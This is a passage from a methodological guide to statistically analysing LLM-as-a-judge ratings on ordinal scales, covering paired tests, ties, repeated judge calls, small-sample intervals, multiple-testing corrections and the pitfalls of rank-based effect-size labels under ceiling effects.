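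A test of whether the distributions differ in any way can detect such cases. For this purpose, Karch prefers tests such as Kolmogorov-Smirnov to the Mann-Whitney test. Kolmogorov-Smirnov measures the largest gap between the cumulative shares of two groups. But a significant result doesn't show which system is safer. Choosing a level that counts as a failure and reporting the share of ratings at or below it is more useful.

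In the running example, 1 of A's 100 outputs and 8 of B's got a 2 or lower. The 95% Wilson confidence intervals for these proportions are 0.2% to 5.4% for A and 4.1% to 15.0% for B. Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions in small samples, gives a p-value of 0.035. This is much weaker evidence than the 0.00005 for the full set of ratings, because only nine outputs failed. But it directly compares the rates of rare failures, whereas the Brunner-Munzel result depends mostly on fours and fives.

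The evaluator should choose the failure level before seeing the ratings, since trying each level gives several chances of a false positive. The report should also give the count at every level, so that readers can choose a different failure level. In a survey that Karch uses as an example, 14,430 women and 12,199 men said how often they had recently felt depressed. Counting ties as half, the probability that a random woman reported more frequent depression than a random man was 0.55, which sounds like a small difference. The full distribution shows that 1.51% of women and 0.98% of men answered "all the time", so the most serious answer was about one and a half times as common among women.

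Showing that failures are rare takes a large sample. At 95% confidence, 100 outputs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3%. Ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300 such outputs, and above 0.1% about 3,000.

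## Paired ratings, repeated judge calls and small samples

In the running example, A and B answered different prompts. Most evaluations give both systems the same prompts, so each rating of A is paired with a rating of B. Easy prompts tend to produce high ratings for both systems, and hard prompts low ones. The Mann-Whitney and Brunner-Munzel tests ignore this pairing. They also compare A's answer to an easy prompt with B's answer to a hard one, and count the differences between prompts as uncertainty about the systems.

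Suppose the counts in the running example had come from 100 shared prompts, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two systems' ratings. A's lead would still be 0.49 points, but its standard error would fall from 0.117 to 0.089 because subtracting B's rating from A's on each prompt cancels out the shared difficulty. Using a test for independent groups would lose this gain in precision.

### The sign test and the signed-rank test

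The sign test counts the prompts on which A scored higher and those on which B did, and ignores ties. If neither system has an advantage, A and B are equally likely to score higher on each untied prompt. The test uses only the order of the two ratings, so renumbering the levels without changing their order can't change its result.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the size of each difference. It subtracts B's rating from A's on every prompt, ranks the differences by absolute size and adds up the ranks of the positive and negative ones separately. Differences of equal size each get the average of their ranks. The p-value measures how unusual the two sums would be under the null hypothesis that the differences are distributed symmetrically around zero, so that each is equally likely to be positive or negative.

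The signed-rank test ranks the paired differences by size, which assumes that those sizes can be compared. A drop from 5 to 4 gets the same rank as a drop from 2 to 1, and a lower rank than a drop from 4 to 2, but an ordinal scale doesn't justify either comparison. The Mann-Whitney test doesn't need this assumption because it ranks the ratings themselves, so an evaluator who switches to the signed-rank test to account for pairing also adds the assumption.

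The following example shows how much this can matter. Two systems, A and B, tie on 80 of 100 prompts. On 15 prompts, A gets a 5 and B a 4. On the other five, A gets a 1 and B a 4. With the usual numerals, 1 to 5, A's 15 one-point wins and five three-point losses cancel out, so the mean difference is 0. The table shows the p-values with these numerals and with 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41. The two versions of the signed-rank test differ in how they treat ties.

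| Test | p-value, levels 1 to 5 | p-value, levels 1, 2, 7, 16, 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed-rank, ties discarded | 0.55 | 0.0004 |
| Signed-rank, ties ranked first | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Sign test | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The first row changes so much because the new numerals make the step from 4 to 5 (25 points) larger than the step from 1 to 4 (15 points). The sign test gives the same result both times, but it counts A's five terrible answers as five ordinary losses.

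### What to do with zero differences

If the running example's counts came from shared prompts, between 35 and 75 of the 100 pairs would be tied, depending on how the ratings paired up. Wilcoxon's treatment discards these zero differences before ranking the rest. Pratt's alternative, from *Remarks on Zeros and Ties in the Wilcoxon Signed Rank Procedures* (1959), ranks the zeros too and then drops their ranks. In the example above, the 80 zeros take ranks 1 to 80, so A's wins get an average rank of 88 and its losses 98. Without the zeros, these averages are 8 and 18. When there are many ties, Pratt's treatment therefore makes large and small differences count almost equally, so its result is close to the sign test's.

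SciPy discards zeros by default, while the commercial package JMP uses Pratt's method. SciPy also offers Pratt's method and a third option, which splits the zeros' ranks between the two sums. SciPy's documentation describes Pratt's method as more conservative, but in the example Pratt's method gives a much smaller p-value than discarding the zeros does. *On methods of handling ties in the wilcoxon signed-rank test* (1973) compared the efficiency of the two methods in large samples and found that each was more efficient in some situations. The evaluator should choose one in advance and name it in the report.

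Giving zero differences no weight in the signed-rank test's rank sums is easier to defend than leaving them out of a sign test, because zero is smaller in absolute value than any other difference. The University of Minnesota course notes *General Instructions* make this argument, though they still call the practice a "fudge". In either test, a p-value based on the untied prompts gives little information about how often the systems differ.

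### An effect size that ignores ties

The effect size that usually accompanies the signed-rank test is the matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation. If R₊ and R₋ are the sums of the positive and negative ranks, then

matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation = (R₊ − R₋) / (R₊ + R₋)

The matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose two systems answer 60 prompts and tie on 48, A leads by one point on 10, and B leads by one point on 2. Dropping the ties leaves 12 differences, all with rank 6.5, so R₊ is 65, R₋ is 13 and the correlation is 52 / 78 = 0.67. The correlation is this high because it excludes the ties. A's mean gain over all 60 prompts is only 8 / 60 = 0.13 points, and the two systems get the same rating on four prompts out of five.

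Adding ties doesn't change the correlation. The next table keeps the 10 wins and 2 losses and varies only the number of ties.

| Prompts | Ties | Rank-biserial, ties dropped | Rank-biserial, ties kept | Mean gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 60 | 48 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 600 | 588 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The fourth column uses a definition from Arawjo. It takes every pair of prompts, including each prompt paired with itself, and averages the two differences. The effect size is the share of these averages that favor A minus the share that favor B. Tied prompts stay in the calculation and pull the result towards zero.

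The matched-pairs correlation also differs from Cliff's delta, although both are called "rank-biserial". If all the ratings in the 60-prompt example are fours and fives, Cliff's delta is 0.13. Readers who find a rank-biserial correlation of 0.67 in a paired study therefore need to know how the software treated ties. They can work this out if the study reports the numbers of wins, ties and losses (10, 48 and 2 in the example).

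The evidence for A in this example is modest. The exact sign test gives a p-value of 0.039, whether there are 12 prompts or 600. For the 60 prompts, a paired t-test of whether the mean difference is zero gives a p-value of 0.02 and a 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.24 points.

### Repeated calls are not new prompts

Many evaluators call the judge several times per output, or have each system answer every prompt several times. Fifty prompts with ten calls each produce 500 scores, but ten scores of the same output mostly repeat the same information. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how similar they are. Here it is the share of the variance in single scores that comes from stable differences between outputs, with the rest coming from variation between calls. With m scores per prompt, the variance of the overall mean is larger than it would be for independent scores by a factor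 called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

With ten calls and an ICC of 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2, so the 500 scores are equivalent to about 500 / 8.2 = 61 independent ones. A test that treats all 500 as independent uses a standard error that is too small by a factor of 2.9. If two equal systems were scored on separate sets of prompts, the test would give a significant difference in about 49% of comparisons instead of 5%.

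More calls add little in this case. Two calls per prompt are equivalent to 56 independent scores, ten to 61, and an unlimited number to only 62.5. Repeated calls add less when the judge is more consistent. In a paired comparison, the evaluator should calculate the ICC from the differences between the systems. This ICC is often lower than the ICC for single scores, because the systems share part of the stable variation, which cancels out in the differences.

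For the repeated 1 to 10 scores in Yagubyan's study, the intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. At these values, ten calls on each of 50 prompts would give about as much information as 81 and 63 independent scores, respectively. Repeated scores of the same response had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so a single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points. The average gaps between competing responses were only 0.19 and 0.36 points.

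Yagubyan also attributes 44.7% of the score variance to differences between calls. Both ICCs imply a lower share (42% and 23%), so the variance and ICC calculations probably pooled the scores differently. The scores were also so close to the ceiling that there was little stable variation between responses. The same judges might have a higher ICC on outputs of more varied quality, even if their scores fluctuated just as much, so evaluators should measure the ICC on their own outputs.

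Setting the judge's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to 0 reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. In Yagubyan's pairwise comparisons, the share of verdicts that went against the majority fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At the default temperature, a single verdict matched the majority of 50 in 86.6% of cases, and reaching 95% required a majority vote of 11 verdicts. Repeating calls is therefore useful when the verdict on a particular pair matters. For comparing two systems overall, it is usually better to use the extra calls on new prompts.

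Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, work out how much each kind of repetition can achieve. With n prompts, m answers per prompt and K judges per answer, the random part of the variance of a system's mean score is

prompt variance / n + answer variance / (n × m) + residual variance / (n × m × K)

Only adding prompts reduces all three terms. Differences in severity between judges add a fourth term, which adding prompts or answers cannot reduce.

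Zhu and colleagues estimated these variances for five systems, each scored by five judges. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations scored from 1 to 10, Llama 3.3 70B had a prompt variance of 0.88, an answer variance of 0.24 and a residual variance of 1.13. With one answer per prompt and one judge, the random standard error is 0.17 points. Ten answers per prompt would lower it to 0.11, while ten times as many prompts would lower it to 0.05.

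Repetition helps more when the prompts are alike. On MindEval, a benchmark of simulated therapy sessions, Llama's prompt variance was only 0.014. Ten sessions per scenario would cut the random variance there by 78%, compared with 55% for ten answers per prompt on MT-Bench. Both percentages are somewhat optimistic because the residual includes a judge's tendency to favor a system on particular prompts, which more answers scored by the same judge would not average out.

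Repeated runs can also make results look more precise than they are. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, had GPT-4o Mini score 200 outputs per task ten times. The 95% intervals for the mean scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide, but the typical gap between neighboring models in the ranking was about as small. *MÖVE* therefore recommends reading the ranking as broad tiers. Intervals from repeated scoring of the same outputs reflect only variation in the judge's scores and leave out the additional uncertainty about performance on other prompts.

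### Three ways to analyze repeated scores

The simplest remedy is to average each system's scores on each prompt and run a paired test with one difference per prompt. Averaging breaks ties but assumes equal steps between the levels. A majority vote avoids that assumption, but it gives an output a 5 whether the ten scores are all fives or six fives and four fours. *LLM-as-a-Judge* used majority votes from ten runs of GPT-4o, which correctly left one result per query.

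The second remedy is to resample prompts. The bootstrap draws many new samples from the data, with replacement, and recalculates the result each time. To account for repeated scores, it has to draw each prompt with all its scores rather than drawing scores individually. If several prompts concern the same document or come from the same template, it should draw them together.

The third is a mixed model, a regression that gives each prompt its own random effect and so separates variation between prompts from variation within them. It can handle unequal numbers of calls and several judges at once, but it needs enough prompts to estimate the variation between them. For a balanced comparison of two systems, averaging gives much the same answer and is less prone to error.

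### Simulations with fewer than 100 prompts

Many evaluations use only a few dozen prompts, and methods that work in large samples can fail in small ones. Arawjo tested this with simulations for evalstats, a Python package that automatically chooses statistical methods for AI evaluations. To simulate ratings from 1 to 5, Arawjo drew normally distributed scores and rounded them. The simulations covered 13 distribution shapes, including eight combinations of average and spread, three with a floor or ceiling and two with ratings piled up at both ends. Arawjo also varied the correlation between the systems' scores and set the true difference between systems to 0, 0.2 or 0.4 standard deviations.

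The table shows how often 95% confidence intervals for the mean paired difference contained the true value. Each combination of conditions had 300 simulated data sets, and the worst case is the lowest coverage for any combination.

| Interval | Average coverage (%) | With 15 prompts (%) | With 100 prompts (%) | Worst case (%) | Average width (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal-inverse-gamma | 95.2 | 95.3 | 95.1 | 87.3 | 0.52 |
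| Logit-t | 95.0 | 94.9 | 95.1 | 89.0 | 0.55 |
| Ordinary t | 94.7 | 94.2 | 95.1 | 74.0 | 0.54 |
| Smooth bootstrap | 95.7 | 95.0 | 96.3 | 70.3 | 0.57 |
| Percentile bootstrap | 93.2 | 91.3 | 94.6 | 70.3 | 0.50 |
| BCa bootstrap | 92.3 | 89.3 | 94.3 | 56.3 | 0.51 |

Arawjo recommends the normal-inverse-gamma interval for paired Likert data because it had the best balance of width and coverage. This Bayesian method combines the observed differences with a weak prior assumption about their mean and variance. The logit-t interval, a t interval calculated on a stretched scale, was slightly wider but had a better worst case.

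The percentile bootstrap takes the middle 95% of the resampled means as its interval. This interval is too narrow in small samples, partly because the method treats the observed spread as the true spread. With 15 roughly normal differences, it is about 12% narrower than the t interval, which allows for uncertainty about the spread. The BCa version adjusts the percentiles for bias and skew, but did even worse. The smooth bootstrap adds a little random noise to each draw. This made the intervals wide enough on average, but they became too wide as samples grew.

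Ties cause a more serious failure. If two systems differ on 5% of prompts, there is a 46% chance that they will tie on all 15 prompts in a sample. Every resample then has a mean difference of 0, so the interval shrinks to a single point. The ordinary t interval also shrinks to a point, but the normal-inverse-gamma interval keeps a positive width because of its prior.

The differences between the tests were smaller. Averaged over the conditions with Likert data, the paired t-test had a false-positive rate of 4.7% and power of 49.2%, compared with 4.1% and 47.2% for the signed-rank test and 2.5% and 40.8% for the sign test. Arawjo recommends the signed-rank test because it is slightly cautious in small samples, is familiar and makes no parametric assumptions. However, the t-test did at least as well on these figures, and the signed-rank test still assumes that the paired differences are distributed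 symmetrically when neither system has an advantage.

The simulations are less informative about severe ceilings. The simulated distribution closest to the top of the scale had a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.65 before rounding, which gives about 50% fives, compared with 80% for system A. Arawjo checked other kinds of scores against real benchmarks but found no large benchmarks with Likert ratings. The package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 prompts, and with a heavy ceiling even 15 prompts may leave only two or three untied pairs.

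### Several rating dimensions

Judges often rate each output on several dimensions, and each additional test adds another chance of a false positive. If two systems are equal, six independent tests have a 26% chance (1 − 0.95⁶) of giving at least one p-value below 0.05. *LLM-as-a-Judge* considered three corrections for its comparisons of relevance, completeness, hallucination and other qualities. For example, six dimensions might give p-values of 0.004, 0.009, 0.012, 0.03, 0.20 and 0.60.

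- The Bonferroni correction compares each p-value with 0.05 / 6 = 0.0083, so only the first is significant.
- Holm's method compares the smallest with 0.05 / 6, the next with 0.05 / 5 and so on, and stops at the first failure. The first three are significant.
- The Benjamini-Hochberg method compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/6, the next with 0.05 × 2/6 and so on, and accepts everything up to the last success. The first four are significant.

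Bonferroni and Holm limit the chance of any false positive to 5%. Holm has at least as much power, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni for p-values. Benjamini-Hochberg limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, which is a weaker guarantee. *LLM-as-a-Judge* uses this method because the study was exploratory. If a company will release a system when any one dimension improves, Holm's method is safer. Naming one main dimension before collecting the ratings avoids much of the multiple-testing problem.

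In Arawjo's simulations of 3 to 20 systems with Likert ratings on the same prompts, Holm's method separated the best system from all the others in 39.4% of cases. Shaffer's method, which uses the logical links between pairwise comparisons, and the Romano-Wolf method, which resamples the data to account for their correlation, each did so in 40.5%. Arawjo recommends Romano-Wolf for 30 or more prompts and Shaffer for fewer, but an evaluator whose software offers only Holm would find the best system about one percentage point less often.

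The number of prompts matters far more. One of Arawjo's demonstrations compared eight versions of an instruction for sorting support tickets, which formed 28 pairs, and scored each answer as right or wrong. The corrected intervals ruled out the worst version in only 3% of repeated draws with 20 tickets, but in 97% with 80.

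## Rank-based effect sizes and the meaning of medium and large

A p-value usually shrinks as the sample grows, even if the difference between two systems stays the same. An effect size measures how large that difference is. Rank tests have several effect sizes, and researchers often label their values "small", "medium" or "large". In the running example, all three labels can be justified, depending on the measure and the cut-offs.

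### Wins, losses and odds

In the running example, A wins 39.3% of the pairs and B wins 12.4%, so the probability of superiority, p, is 0.635 with ties counted as half. Cliff's delta subtracts the losses from the wins:

delta = P(A > B) − P(B > A) = 2p − 1

In the example, delta is 0.393 − 0.124 = 0.27, so out of 100 random pairs, A would win about 27 more than B. Delta ranges from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the systems are stochastically equal.

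The win odds express the same information as a ratio:

win odds = p / (1 − p) = (1 + delta) / (1 − delta)

The win odds here are 0.635 / 0.365 = 1.74. With ties split evenly, A wins 1.74 pairs for every pair that B wins. The win ratio leaves out the ties and is much higher, at 39.3 / 12.4 = 3.2.

These formulas only rescale p, so they also convert its confidence interval. The Brunner-Munzel interval for p, 0.57 to 0.70, becomes 0.14 to 0.40 for delta and 1.33 to 2.32 for the win odds.

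The same quantities have other names in other fields. *Five New Nonparametric Estimators of Common Language Effect Size* (Metsämuuronen, 2025) shows that Cliff's delta, the rank-biserial correlation and Somers' D are identical for two independent groups. The probability of superiority is also called the Vargha-Delaney A and, in machine learning, the area under the ROC curve (AUC). A reader who knows any one of these can calculate the others, as long as the study counted ties as half.

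### Two quantities called r

Another common effect size is the z-score of the Mann-Whitney test divided by the square root of the total number of outputs, N. In the example, it is 3.98 / √200 = 0.28. Researchers usually call it r, but many also use r for the rank-biserial correlation, which is 0.27 in the example. The two values are close here only because two distortions nearly cancel.

Without ties, the formula for the variance of U gives, in all but very small samples,

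z / √N ≈ delta × √(3 × n_A × n_B) / N

With equal groups, the factor after delta is √(3/4), or about 0.87, so z/√N can't exceed 0.87 even if every output of A beats every output of B. The limit falls to 0.75 if one group is three times as large as the other, and to 0.52 if nine times as large. A study with unequal groups will therefore report a smaller z/√N for the same delta than one with equal groups.

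Ties work in the opposite direction. They reduce the standard deviation of U, which makes z larger for a given delta. In the running example, this raises z/√N from 0.23 to 0.28. If A received only fives and B only fours, z/√N would be almost exactly 1.

With paired ratings, the effect size also depends on what N counts. In the previous section's example of 60 prompts with 10 wins, 2 losses and 48 ties, the signed-rank test gives a z of 2.31 when it discards the ties. Dividing by √12, for the untied prompts, gives 0.67, the same as the matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation. Dividing by √60, for all prompts, gives 0.30, and by √120, for all ratings, 0.21.

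*MemeBuddy* (2026), a study of audio versions of memes for blind people, labels an r of 0.10 to 0.18 "small" and an r of 0.25 to 0.38 "small–moderate" for signed-rank tests on clarity ratings. These values are comparable with another study's only if both used the same formula and the same N. Readers can check this if each paper specifies its measure, for example as "z/√N, N = 60 prompts" or "matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation".

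Delta is the better choice for independent groups because it can be read directly as the proportion of wins minus the proportion of losses, and its range doesn't depend on the group sizes.

### Where the labels come from

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 as indicative values for a small, medium and large d. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) recounts his reasoning that a small effect is comparable to how much taller girls aged 16 are, on average, than girls a year younger, while a medium effect is visible to the naked eye. Cohen warned that the meanings of "small", "medium" and "large" depend on the field, the subject and the research method.

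*Statistical sensitiveness for science* (2016) lists Cohen's values for correlations as 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50, and researchers often apply them to z/√N as well. These cut-offs are stricter than those for d. For two equal-sized groups of normally distributed scores, a d of 0.8, which counts as large, corresponds to a z/√N of only 0.37, which counts as medium.

Two other sets of cut-offs translate Cohen's values for d into rank-based measures. Both translations assume two normal distributions with equal spread, whose means lie d standard deviations apart. In that case

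p = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is again the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. For d = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, this gives 0.556, 0.638 and 0.714. András Vargha and Harold Delaney's cut-offs for p, 0.56, 0.64 and 0.71, are the same numbers rounded to two decimals. They correspond to a delta of 0.12, 0.28 and 0.42.

*Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analyses Methods for Agent-Based Mathematical Models* (2019) confirms this origin and advises modelers not to use the cut-offs blindly. It treats each value as the top of its band, so a p between 0.56 and 0.64, such as the running example's 0.635, is medium. Others treat each value as the bottom of its band, which makes the same p small.

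The most common cut-offs for delta itself are 0.147, 0.33 and 0.474. Researchers usually credit them to a 2006 conference paper by Jeanine Romano and colleagues. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* took the values from a software package's documentation because the conference paper was not accessible online. Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025), in *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks*, credit the same numbers to Cohen.

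There is some truth in both attributions. Meissel and Yao (2024), in *Using Cliff's Delta as a Non-Parametric Effect Size Measure*, explain that the cut-offs come from Cohen's table of non-overlap, which Romano and colleagues used as a "bridge" between d and delta. To calculate the non-overlap, draw both bell curves and take the total area that they cover, counting the shared part once. The non-overlap is the share of this area that lies under only one curve:

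non-overlap = (2Φ(d/2) − 1) / Φ(d/2)

The next table compares this quantity with the delta of the same two distributions.

| Cohen's d | p | Cliff's delta | Non-overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.556 | 0.11 | 0.148 |
| 0.5 | 0.638 | 0.28 | 0.330 |
| 0.8 | 0.714 | 0.43 | 0.474 |

The last column matches the cut-offs credited to Romano and colleagues, apart from a rounding difference in the first row, but it isn't Cliff's delta. Its values can serve as cut-offs for delta only if delta measures non-overlap. Meissel and Yao state that it does. *Ecology, Spatial Structure, and Selection Pressure Induce Strong Signatures in Phylogenetic Structure* (2024), a study of simulated evolution, states the same but credits the cut-offs to another paper, by Melinda Hess and Jeffrey Kromrey.

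Delta can be 0 even when two sets of ratings don't overlap at any value. Suppose one system gets only threes, while another gets half ones and half fives. Each system has the higher rating in half of the pairs, so delta is 0.

The cut-offs for delta are therefore stricter than Cohen's cut-offs for d. For normal distributions with equal spread, deltas of 0.147, 0.33 and 0.474 correspond to d values of about 0.26, 0.60 and 0.90. Researchers can still use the delta cut-offs as a convention, but they aren't equivalent to Cohen's.

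The mistake also affects conversions of individual results. Meissel and Yao compare teachers' ratings of 30 pupils at one school and 25 at another on a four-level scale. Delta is 0.12, which the bridge converts to a d of 0.16, but d calculated directly from the ratings is 0.31. They attribute the whole gap to d being biased on non-normal data. However, the formula for normal distributions converts a delta of 0.12 to a d of 0.21, so about a third of the gap comes from the bridge. The 95% interval for delta runs from −0.17 to 0.39, which is too wide to justify any effect-size label.

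### The labels in published studies

Many recent studies use the cut-offs credited to Romano and colleagues. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) applies them to repeated brand recommendations by language models. *Automatic Assistance to Reduce Information Overload during Software Issue Report Understanding* (Tamanna, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) applies them to the evaluation of a tool that summarizes software problems.

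In *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, Scharrenberg and Sun (2026) had GPT-5-nano judge how closely language-model outputs resembled literary works, on five-level scales converted to values from 0 to 1. They report Cliff's delta but label it with Cohen's cut-offs for d (0.2, 0.5 and 0.8). For normal distributions, a delta of 0.8 corresponds to a d of about 1.8, so "large" here requires a much bigger difference than Cohen's cut-off of d = 0.8. A delta of 0.48 is small by their cut-offs but large by those credited to Romano and colleagues.

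Cut-offs for d vary too. *A Pragmatic Framework for Bayesian Utility Magnitude-Based Decisions* (2025) keeps 0.2 for a small effect but requires 0.6 for a moderate one and 1.2 for a large one. These values come from cut-offs for correlations.

The next table applies the various systems to the running example. Unless noted otherwise, each cut-off is the lowest value that earns the label.

| Effect size | Value | Cut-offs for small, medium and large | Label |
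|---|---|---|---|
| d, divided by B's standard deviation | 0.48 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | Small |
| d, pooled standard deviation | 0.59 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | Medium |
| d, pooled standard deviation | 0.59 | 0.2, 0.6, 1.2 | Small |
| d, divided by A's standard deviation | 0.85 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | Large |
| Cliff's delta | 0.27 | 0.147, 0.33, 0.474 | Small |
| Cliff's delta | 0.27 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | Small |
| p | 0.635 | 0.56, 0.64, 0.71 | Small |
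| p | 0.635 | 0.56, 0.64, 0.71 as upper limits | Medium |
| z/√N | 0.28 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | Small |
| Delta without ties | 0.52 | 0.147, 0.33, 0.474 | Large |

The last row divides the difference between wins and losses by the number of untied pairs: (3,934 − 1,237) / 5,171 = 0.52. This is the Goodman-Kruskal gamma, and Metsämuuronen builds one of the five new effect sizes on it. It measures how much more often A wins than loses, counting only pairs in which the judge rated the two outputs differently. That can be useful, but with a heavy ceiling it excludes most of the data. A reader who mistakes 0.52 for an ordinary Cliff's delta will greatly overestimate A's lead.

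The delta of 0.27 is uncertain. Its interval runs from 0.14, which counts as negligible (below 0.147), to 0.40, which counts as medium (above 0.33). With 100 outputs per system, even an evaluator who fixes the measure and the cut-offs in advance can't be sure of the label.

*How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* has a much larger sample but a similar problem. It tested whether words such as "not" and "most" make people disagree more, using 3,113 sentence pairs that were each labeled by 100 people. Delta was −0.284, with a 95% interval of −0.332 to −0.235. The paper called this effect small, but it is medium under Vargha and Delaney's cut-offs, so the label depended more on the choice of convention than on sampling error.

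### The upper limit set by the ceiling

On a scale with a top level, delta has a limit that depends on the baseline. Suppose B is the baseline and a share b of its outputs gets a 5. A new system can at best tie with those outputs, because no rating is higher. It can beat only the remaining share, 1 − b. Therefore

delta ≤ 1 − b

A system that receives only fives reaches this limit, since its ratings are higher than every rating below 5 and never lower than any other. In the running example, 55% of B's outputs got a 5, so the highest possible delta against B is 0.45, and no system could reach the 0.474 needed for a "large" effect.

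| Baseline's share of fives (%) | Highest possible delta | Highest possible win odds | Best possible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.60 | 4.00 | Large |
| 55 | 0.45 | 2.64 | Medium |
| 70 | 0.30 | 1.86 | Small |
| 90 | 0.10 | 1.22 | Negligible |

The last row is the most troubling because a system that fixes every shortcoming of a baseline with 90% fives gets a "negligible" effect. If the baseline's other ratings are all fours, Cohen's d for the same comparison is 0.47 and delta without ties is 1.00. These figures are all calculated correctly, but readers could draw very different conclusions depending on which one they see.

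Delta can be large for a decline from B even though it can't be for an improvement. Only 2% of B's outputs got a 1, so a worse system could lose to nearly all of them, and delta could fall as low as −0.98. For this reason alone, an evaluator who tracks successive versions of a model might see only small gains but occasional large losses.

Dividing delta by its limit gives the share of the possible gain that the new system achieved. For A, this is 0.27 / 0.45 = 0.60, or 60% of the gain available on this scale, which is more informative than calling A's lead "small".

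This ratio can vary widely from sample to sample when few baseline outputs score below five. With 97 fives in 100 outputs, for example, the limit is 0.03 and depends on three outputs. The ratio's confidence interval must therefore allow for uncertainty in the limit, for instance by recalculating both delta and the limit in each bootstrap sample. The ratio also misses differences in quality that the scale doesn't capture, such as those between two outputs rated five.

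Robust versions of d don't avoid the problem either. *The Dice Roll Method* reports a d based on trimmed means, which discard the lowest and highest 20% of the values. Trimming makes sense for its data, which are skewed counts with many zeros. In the running example, trimming would discard all 20 of A's ratings below 5 and all 20 of B's ratings of 3 or lower, which include every failure in the data.

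### Large labels for small differences

The ceiling can make an important improvement look small. An unimportant improvement can also look large, because delta, like p, ignores how large each win is. If A gets only fives, delta is 1 whether B gets only fours or only ones.

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) compared language-model judges with people on two tasks, rating how positive and how toxic a sentence was. For each task, they combined ten models, three prompts and four rating scales into 120 judge designs, or 240 in total. Each design rated 501 sentences for sentiment or 521 for toxicity. They converted all ratings to a scale of 1 to 7 and compared them with the averages of 10 or 15 human ratings per sentence.

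The ratings of 67% of the designs differed significantly from the human averages. For 24%, the matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation was at least 0.30, which Vaugrante and Hagendorff count as a medium to large effect. Yet only 7% of the designs were off by more than 0.3 points on average, and the mean deviation across all designs was 0.11 points.

The contrast is clearest for sentiment. The effect was medium or large for 19 of the 120 designs, but only one design had an average shift of more than 0.2 points on the seven-point scale. At least 18 designs therefore had a medium or large effect with an average shift of 0.2 points or less.

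The matched-pairs correlation depends on how consistently the differences point in one direction, and multiplying all of them by ten wouldn't change it. A judge that rated every sentence 0.05 points above the human average would have a correlation of 1, the largest possible effect. Small differences are more likely to produce a large correlation here because the human averages are rarely whole numbers, so few of them exactly match the judge's ratings.

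For toxicity, the effect-size labels agreed better with the deviations in points. 73% of the designs had a medium or large effect, and 73% were off by more than 0.2 points on a scale from −3 to 3. The average deviation was 0.31 points and the largest was 0.76.

A small effect doesn't mean that a judge is accurate, either, because an effect size for the average shift doesn't measure the error on single outputs. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also tested VADER and TextBlob, two older programs that rate sentiment using word lists and rules. The programs' rank-biserial correlations were only 0.02 and 0.01, because ratings that were too high balanced those that were too low. But on a typical sentence the programs were off by 1.18 and 1.46 points, compared with 0.37 points for the language-model judges.

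Vaugrante and Hagendorff present their cut-offs, such as 0.2 points, as descriptive aids, not as standards for a reliable judge. Whether 0.3 points matters depends on the use. It would hardly affect a filter that removes only the most toxic sentences, but it could decide a comparison between two systems whose averages are 0.2 points apart.

Averaging scores from repeated judge calls can also turn a small effect into a large one. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) averages the repeated scores for each scenario before calculating delta, then resamples the 30 scenarios to get a confidence interval. This is a sound way to handle repeated calls, but the averaging changes delta.

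Suppose that every output of one system has a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, while for the other system these chances are reversed. With one call per output, the first system wins 36% of the pairs and loses 16%, so delta is 0.20. With the average of ten independent calls, delta is 0.63, and with unlimited calls it approaches 1. The difference in means stays at 0.2 points throughout. Both 0.20 and 0.63 are correct, the first for single ratings and the second for averages of ten, so a study that reports delta should state how many calls went into each score.

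### Reading and reporting an effect

Reporting several plain numbers instead of one label remedies these problems. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, recommends reporting the absolute effect in natural units first, then the relative effect where it helps, and then the confidence interval, with the p-value as supporting information.

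The natural units for ordinal ratings are points and shares of outputs. Rahman and colleagues report mean differences with intervals alongside Cliff's delta, because delta doesn't show the actual size of a difference. A mean difference in points assumes equal steps between ratings, so a report should also give the count at each rating. In the running example, A has 25 more fives than B per 100 outputs, and 5% of A's outputs got a 3 or lower, compared with 20% of B's.

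A percentage difference between mean ratings has no meaning because the scale has no true zero. A's mean of 4.74 is 12% higher than B's 4.25, but it would be 15% higher if the levels ran from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5. Counts have a true zero, so the share of outputs rated below 5 can be compared in relative terms. It falls from 45% for B to 20% for A, a reduction of 56%.

A short report on the running example could read as follows:

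The judge rated each output once and gave a 5, the top rating, to 80 of A's 100 outputs and 55 of B's 100. A's mean rating was 0.49 points higher (95% interval 0.26 to 0.72). Across all pairs of one output from A and one from B, A's had the higher rating in 39%, B's in 12%, and 48% were ties, so Cliff's delta was 0.27 (95% interval 0.14 to 0.40). Delta could not have exceeded 0.45, because A could at best tie with B's 55 outputs rated 5.

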